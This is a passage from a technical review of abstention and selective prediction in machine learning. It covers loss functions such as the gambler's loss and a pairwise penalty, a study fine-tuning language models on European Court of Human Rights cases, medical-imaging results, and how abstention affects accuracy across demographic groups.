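Thresholds miss the errors that matter most, but the study does not test whether models therefore need training to abstain. It instead changes preference training, in which a model learns to favour one response over another. The new loss stops rewarding the model once the gap between the two responses reaches a limit, which is tighter when the original model is uncertain. After eight epochs, a Mistral model trained this way made 1,559 confident errors, compared with 2,409 under the standard loss. After one epoch, the difference was only 39 errors.

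Another experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that a better score could still help. They trained probes on the internal activations of Mistral models, using equal numbers of confident right and confident wrong answers. On a model given ten epochs of standard preference training, the probes had a refinement of 0.77 to 0.80 in the middle and late layers. Output confidence reached only 0.66 in a similar test on the Mistral assistant. The network's activations evidently contain information about its errors that is missing from its output probabilities. Abstention training might teach the network to use that information, but a probe can use it without changing the answers.

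### Training a separate judge of the answers

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared two ways of judging whether Qwen3-14B's answers were right. The first was a trained selector, a copy of the model with a small set of added weights. The baseline was the original model's own judgement of whether each answer was true, with its probabilities recalibrated on held-out questions. The original model wrote all the answers, and both systems judged the same ones, so better answering could not explain any of the difference between them.

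The systems were supposed to answer only when the chance of being right exceeded 65% or, in a stricter test, 85%. Averaged over the two thresholds on TriviaQA, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among its answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. At the 65% threshold, both systems answered about 40% of the questions, with an error rate of 16.2% for the selector and 23.0% for the baseline. Refinement rose from 0.779 to 0.852, and the selector did better with all three seeds.

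The extra labels alone do not explain the gain. When Terven and colleagues used the selector's 8,000 training examples only to recalibrate the original score, selective performance hardly changed. This recalibration keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, whereas the selector could learn which questions and answers were less reliable.

Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to answer or abstain, with no clear result. They tested four variants with three seeds each. A right answer scored 1 minus the required threshold, a wrong answer lost the threshold, and abstaining scored zero. The best variant averaged 0.009 per question on TriviaQA, compared with 0.024 for the recalibrated baseline and 0.042 for the selector. Making the reward depend on the requested threshold helped with two seeds and hurt with the third.

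The comparison between the two routes is not fair, because the reinforcement learning used only 504 questions and the selector used 2,000. The way the algorithm compares responses may again be part of the problem. If the model answers every time, a harsher threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. Each reinforcement-learning run took about two hours and each selector about 40 minutes, so computing time was not the obstacle.

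The selector was only partly successful on NQ-Open, a dataset of questions people typed into a search engine. Its ranking was still much better than the baseline's, with a refinement of 0.787 against 0.648. But Terven and colleagues had calibrated its probabilities only on TriviaQA, and 43% of the answers it gave on NQ-Open were wrong. That was too many for either threshold, so by their score it would have done better to abstain on everything. Strict automatic grading exaggerated the problem by rejecting some correct answers for their wording. After a partial human review corrected the cases it found, the selector's average score was −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering was better or worse than abstaining.

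## A fine-tuning study on court cases in which the two methods diverged

Unlike the comparisons above, *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (T.Y.S.S, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested both the gambler's loss and the pairwise penalty on the same networks, five language models fine-tuned on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The paper reports that the penalty improved selective performance on every task without making the answers worse, while the gambler's loss kept the answers about as good but made selective performance worse. Averages of the appendix results for each model and confidence score fit these findings less neatly.

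### Fourteen decisions per case

The court decides whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The dataset holds the facts of about 11,000 cases: 9,000 from 2001 to 2016 for training, 1,000 from 2016 and 2017 for validation, and 1,000 from 2017 to 2019 for testing. The classifier gives a yes-or-no answer for each of 14 articles of the convention. In the allegations task, it predicts which articles the applicant accuses the state of violating. In the violations task, which is harder, it predicts which articles the court found the state had violated. In a third task, the classifier again predicts violations but also receives the list of allegations.

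T.Y.S.S and colleagues avoid calling this forecasting because the facts come from the judgment itself. The court often finalises those facts only after it knows the outcome, so their wording can reveal the result.

The five pretrained models differ mainly in their training text. BERT-base was trained on general English and InCaseLawBERT on American and Indian law. The training text for LegalBERT and for LexLM, which comes in a base and a large size, also included documents from the human rights court. T.Y.S.S and colleagues trained each model with four losses: the ordinary loss, the ordinary loss plus the pairwise penalty, the ordinary loss plus a penalty on calibration error, and the gambler's loss. They ranked the answers by softmax response and by three scores from ten runs with dropout. Two of these scores are the average and the variance of the probabilities. The third, BALD, is high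 when the runs give predictions that are individually confident but disagree with one another, so a high value is a reason to abstain.

This makes 80 configurations per task, with results averaged over five seeds.

### What the averages show

The table shows the appendix results averaged over the five models. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over articles, so a rare article counts as much as a common one. The AURC values appear to be sums over the thousand test cases, as in Xin and colleagues' tables. T.Y.S.S and colleagues report refinement with 0 as the best value, but the table reverses the scale so that 1 is best.

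| Task and loss | Macro-F1 | AURC, all four scores | AURC, softmax response | AURC, BALD | Refinement, softmax response | Refinement, BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations, ordinary | 62.2 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 16.3 | 0.819 | 0.878 |
| Allegations, pairwise penalty | 63.7 | 18.0 | 22.1 | 16.6 | 0.795 | 0.877 |
| Allegations, calibration penalty | 61.5 | 20.6 | 26.7 | 18.4 | 0.764 | 0.860 |
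| Allegations, gambler's loss | 63.3 | 19.5 | 25.1 | 17.6 | 0.792 | 0.865 |
| Violations, ordinary | 55.8 | 13.4 | 18.6 | 12.2 | 0.852 | 0.913 |
| Violations, pairwise penalty | 56.3 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 11.4 | 0.847 | 0.916 |
| Violations, calibration penalty | 55.1 | 15.7 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Violations, gambler's loss | 55.4 | 14.8 | 23.3 | 11.6 | 0.814 | 0.908 |
| Violations given allegations, ordinary | 57.1 | 12.5 | 17.7 | 10.7 | 0.866 | 0.922 |
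| Violations given allegations, pairwise penalty | 56.3 | 11.6 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 0.865 | 0.937 |
| Violations given allegations, calibration penalty | 55.0 | 14.8 | 25.1 | 11.3 | 0.808 | 0.911 |
| Violations given allegations, gambler's loss | 56.8 | 14.5 | 24.2 | 11.0 | 0.818 | 0.912 |

The pairwise penalty left macro-F1 roughly unchanged. T.Y.S.S and colleagues report that it also lowered the average RPP on all three tasks. But AURC improved only on the two violation tasks, by 3% and 7%, and got 1% worse on allegations. Refinement, averaged over the four scores, also improved only on the violation tasks and fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on allegations.

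The results under softmax response are less favorable to the penalty, even though this is the score it acts on during training. On every task, average refinement by this score was slightly lower than with ordinary training. AURC improved in only 6 of the 15 combinations of model and task, compared with 9 under BALD. The penalty may still have helped in some way that shows up only with dropout, but its design gives no reason to expect that.

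The gambler's loss raised the average AURC by 10% on allegations, 10% on violations and 16% on violations given allegations. Most of the increase came from softmax response, under which AURC rose by 17%, 25% and 36% respectively. Under BALD, AURC was 8% higher on allegations, 4% lower on violations and 2% higher on violations given allegations. Whether the gambler's loss harms selective performance therefore depends heavily on which score is used to rank predictions.

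The choice of score mattered more than the choice of loss. Switching from softmax response to BALD lowered AURC in all 60 combinations of model, loss and task, and for ordinary networks the average reduction was between 24% and 40%. This agrees with Gu and Hopkins on the value of dropout, but not with Xin and colleagues. A court clerk who could run the model ten times per case would gain far more from dropout than from either special loss.

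The tables don't report the spread between seeds, so small differences may be noise, and a few cells look like misprints. For the ordinary LexLM-base on violations, the three dropout scores have almost identical refinement but AURCs of 8.75, 9.97 and 14.45. One refinement value for the penalty, on violations given allegations, is far better than the neighbouring values. Replacing it with a typical value would lower the 0.937 in the table to about 0.927. The large gaps under softmax response would remain despite these problems, but a few wrong cells could noticeably change the penalty's small gains.

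### The penalty on calibration error

The calibration penalty is the expected calibration error of each batch, computed with ten confidence bins. It worsened results on every task, raising average AURC by 16% to 18% and lowering macro-F1 by 0.7 points on both allegations and violations, and by 2.1 points on violations given allegations.

T.Y.S.S and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss not being differentiable. Only the confidence provides a gradient, because whether an answer is right and which bin it falls into both change in jumps.

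Small batches make this worse, and the base models were trained in batches of 8. Suppose all eight answers on an article have a confidence of 0.97 and one is wrong. They fall into the same bin, whose accuracy is 0.875, so the gap is 0.095. The penalty doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within a bin, so it pushes all eight confidences down equally. If the next batch has no errors, it pushes all eight up. At an error rate of 6%, which is roughly what the RPP and refinement figures imply, 61% of batches contain no error on a given article. Whether the penalty pushes confidences up or down therefore depends on which cases happen to be in the batch.

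T.Y.S.S and colleagues don't report calibration error for any of their networks, so it is unknown whether the penalty improved calibration. They write that the pairwise penalty "improves model calibration" and that larger models are overconfident, but their evidence is AURC, RPP and refinement, which measure how confidence ranks the answers rather than how well it is calibrated.

### Payoffs outside the useful range

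T.Y.S.S and colleagues extend every method to this task by treating each article as a separate two-class problem. For two classes, the payoff in the gambler's loss must be between 1 and 2, but they tried payoffs of 1.0, 5.0, 6.5 and 14.0, after four epochs of warm-up.

At a payoff of 1.0, the loss is −log(p_y + p_abstain), which reaches its minimum of zero when the network puts all its probability on abstaining. The gradient never pushes the abstention logit down, so the warm-up can only delay the problem.

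A payoff of 5.0 has the opposite effect. It exceeds the number of classes, so the ideal abstention output is zero for every case. During training, the abstention logit rises only on examples where the true answer has less than a fifth of the probability not placed on abstaining. At 14.0 the limit is about a fourteenth. The output can still learn something from these badly wrong examples, but little in training would make it respond to a case that is simply close. The grid would have suited a single problem with 14 classes, and may have come from one.

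This can't be the whole explanation, because Jaeger and colleagues got good results with a payoff of 10 on a two-class set of tissue images. Still, the court study never tested the gambler's loss at a setting where, in theory, a two-class network should abstain on some cases and answer others.

It is also unclear which part of the trained network caused the gambler's loss to perform poorly. T.Y.S.S and colleagues write that they vary coverage for the gambler's loss by changing a threshold on the abstention logit. But their appendix lists different results for gambler's networks under softmax response and each of the three dropout scores, without explaining how those scores treat the abstention output. They also don't explain whether each article has its own abstention output or all 14 share one.

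If the scores use only the class probabilities, the gambler's loss must have damaged those probabilities, and discarding the abstention output would not help. If the scores include the abstention output, that output could be the cause of the problem. Telling these cases apart would require separate results on the same networks for the abstention output and for softmax response without it, as in the rescoring experiments on images. In either case, the recovery under BALD suggests that the networks still contained usable information about their own errors.

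### Rare and frequent articles

T.Y.S.S and colleagues also grouped the articles by how often the court found each one violated in the training cases. Five articles were below 1%, four between 1% and 10%, four between 10% and 20%, and one between 20% and 40%. They compared refinement across these groups on the violations task.

The pairwise penalty beat ordinary training more clearly on more frequent articles. The gambler's loss did worse than ordinary training on rare articles but about as well as the pairwise penalty on frequent ones. The calibration penalty also did poorly on rare articles.

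They suggest that the pairwise penalty has little to regularise on rare articles because violations of them seldom appear together in a batch. The arithmetic supports this, since with batches of 8, an article violated in 1% of cases has at least one violation in only 8% of batches, compared with 94% for an article violated in 30% of cases. The penalty doesn't strictly need two violations in the same batch, because it can pair one missed violation with any right answer, including a correct "no violation". But a classifier that always answers "no" on a rare article is right more than 99% of the time, so errors of any kind are scarce.

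By this reasoning, LexLM-large should have benefited least, because memory limits held its batches to two cases, which allow at most one right-wrong pair per article. Under softmax response, the penalty raised its AURC by 43% on allegations and 14% on violations, but lowered it by 8% on violations when the model was given the allegations. Under BALD, the penalty helped on both violation tasks, so batch size evidently isn't the only factor.

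They don't explain the gambler's loss results on rare articles. Mishra and colleagues argue that SelectiveNet's selection score, which learns from training errors, has little to learn from when the network gets nearly every training example right. The same argument may also apply to the gambler's loss. On a rare article, the network can be right almost every time from the start of training, without having learned anything about violations.

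This comparison has little data at either extreme. The most frequent group contains only one article. At the other end, an article with violations in under 1% of cases would have fewer than ten in a test set of a thousand if the rate stayed the same, so its refinement may depend on a few errors. These may well be the articles for which a lawyer would most want a warning.

### Skin lesions and cancer reports

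There is little other applied evidence to compare with this. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* describes applications of abstention in medical imaging as comparatively few, and most of those don't train the network to abstain.

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, did test the gambler's loss in fine-tuning. They took networks trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them to tell melanomas from harmless moles, another two-class task. They built four ensembles, each averaging five networks, from different collections of photographs, and trained each ensemble once with the ordinary loss and once with a modified gambler's loss.

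The ensembles trained with the gambler's loss separated melanomas from moles about as well as the ordinary ensembles did (P = 0.665). The area under the curve of accuracy against coverage did not differ significantly (P = 0.327). There was no sign of the improvement that Young and colleagues had expected, though these results don't prove that the two losses are equivalent.

They then tested the networks on two kinds of lesion absent from the training data, actinic and seborrheic keratoses. A network that had learned when to abstain should have rejected many of these, but the networks trained with the gambler's loss rejected them no more often than they rejected melanomas. As in the court study, the loss left the quality of the answers roughly unchanged and did not improve abstention, though here it did no visible harm.

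A classifier with an abstention output can meet a high accuracy target if the user accepts very low coverage. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* gave a network that reads cancer pathology reports a separate abstain class for each of five tasks. When its developers required 97% accuracy on the type of tumour tissue, the network abstained on 78% of the reports. This was not a fine-tuning study. *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses the same family of losses to limit the effect of wrong labels on a network that outlines structures in medical images. That use is closer to data cleaning, where Thulasidasan and colleagues had their best results, than to deciding which answers to withhold.

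### Who gets the remaining errors

Averages over a test set can also hide poor performance on particular groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets on which classifiers tend to learn a misleading shortcut. In one set of chest X-rays, for example, a network trained to detect fluid around the lung can learn to detect the tube that doctors use to treat it. The network then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment.

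They used ordinary networks with softmax response and with dropout, and measured each group's accuracy as coverage fell. Average accuracy improved on every dataset. On MultiNLI (MNLI), cutting coverage to one half raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the network abstained more.

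Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence in its answer, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the answers with margins near zero. If a group's margins follow a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution, abstaining raises the group's accuracy when it starts above 50% and lowers it when it starts below.

The table shows what happens in three hypothetical groups when the classifier answers only at a confidence of 1 or more. Each group's margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 1, 0.25 and −0.25.

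| Mean margin | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy after abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% |

Abstaining helps the strongest group most and harms the weakest, although the same threshold applies to all three groups. The theory doesn't cover every case, since on some of the real datasets the worst group's accuracy first rose and then fell.

A partial remedy is to even out accuracy across groups before letting the model abstain. Jones and colleagues trained networks with group DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Abstaining then improved accuracy for the worst groups on all five datasets, at close to the rate expected from abstaining without regard to group. The method requires group labels for the training data, which are not always available.

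A later study of the same court found large differences in ranking quality between groups. T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury (2025), in *Fairness Beyond Performance*, fine-tuned small language models with the ordinary loss and ranked the answers by softmax response. Refinement, converted so that 1 is best, was 0.91 for applicants in the middle age group, 0.79 for the oldest and 0.74 for those aged 35 or under. It was 0.90 for cases against Central and Eastern European states and 0.72 for cases against other European states.

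The AURC figures seem to show the reverse, and the study concludes that models are overconfident about well-represented groups. But these figures appear to grow with the number of cases, so refinement is the safer measure here. On a Chinese dataset where men are 92% of the training cases, AURC was 1,887 for men and 151 for women, while refinement was nearly the same for both.

Methods for reducing bias didn't reliably help. Some narrowed the gaps between groups in macro-F1 but widened them in AURC or refinement. Drawing equal numbers of cases from each group in every batch worked best on the human rights cases, but no method improved every measure on every dataset.

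Neither Jones and colleagues nor T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury trained networks to abstain, so their results don't show whether the gambler's loss or the pairwise penalty would widen these gaps further. This is worth checking because the results on rare articles were weak, and Pugnana and colleagues found that most abstention methods abstain disproportionately on rare classes.

*FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstaining lowered the error rate but could shift the balance of outcomes between demographic groups in either direction, much as abstaining at random would. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines abstention under British discrimination law. Uncertain predictions are more common for under-represented groups, so a system that abstains on them sends members of those groups to a separate, human decision process more often. According to the paper, justifying this requires the people who take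 over to make fewer mistakes than the model would have, and the available evidence supports that only with qualifications.
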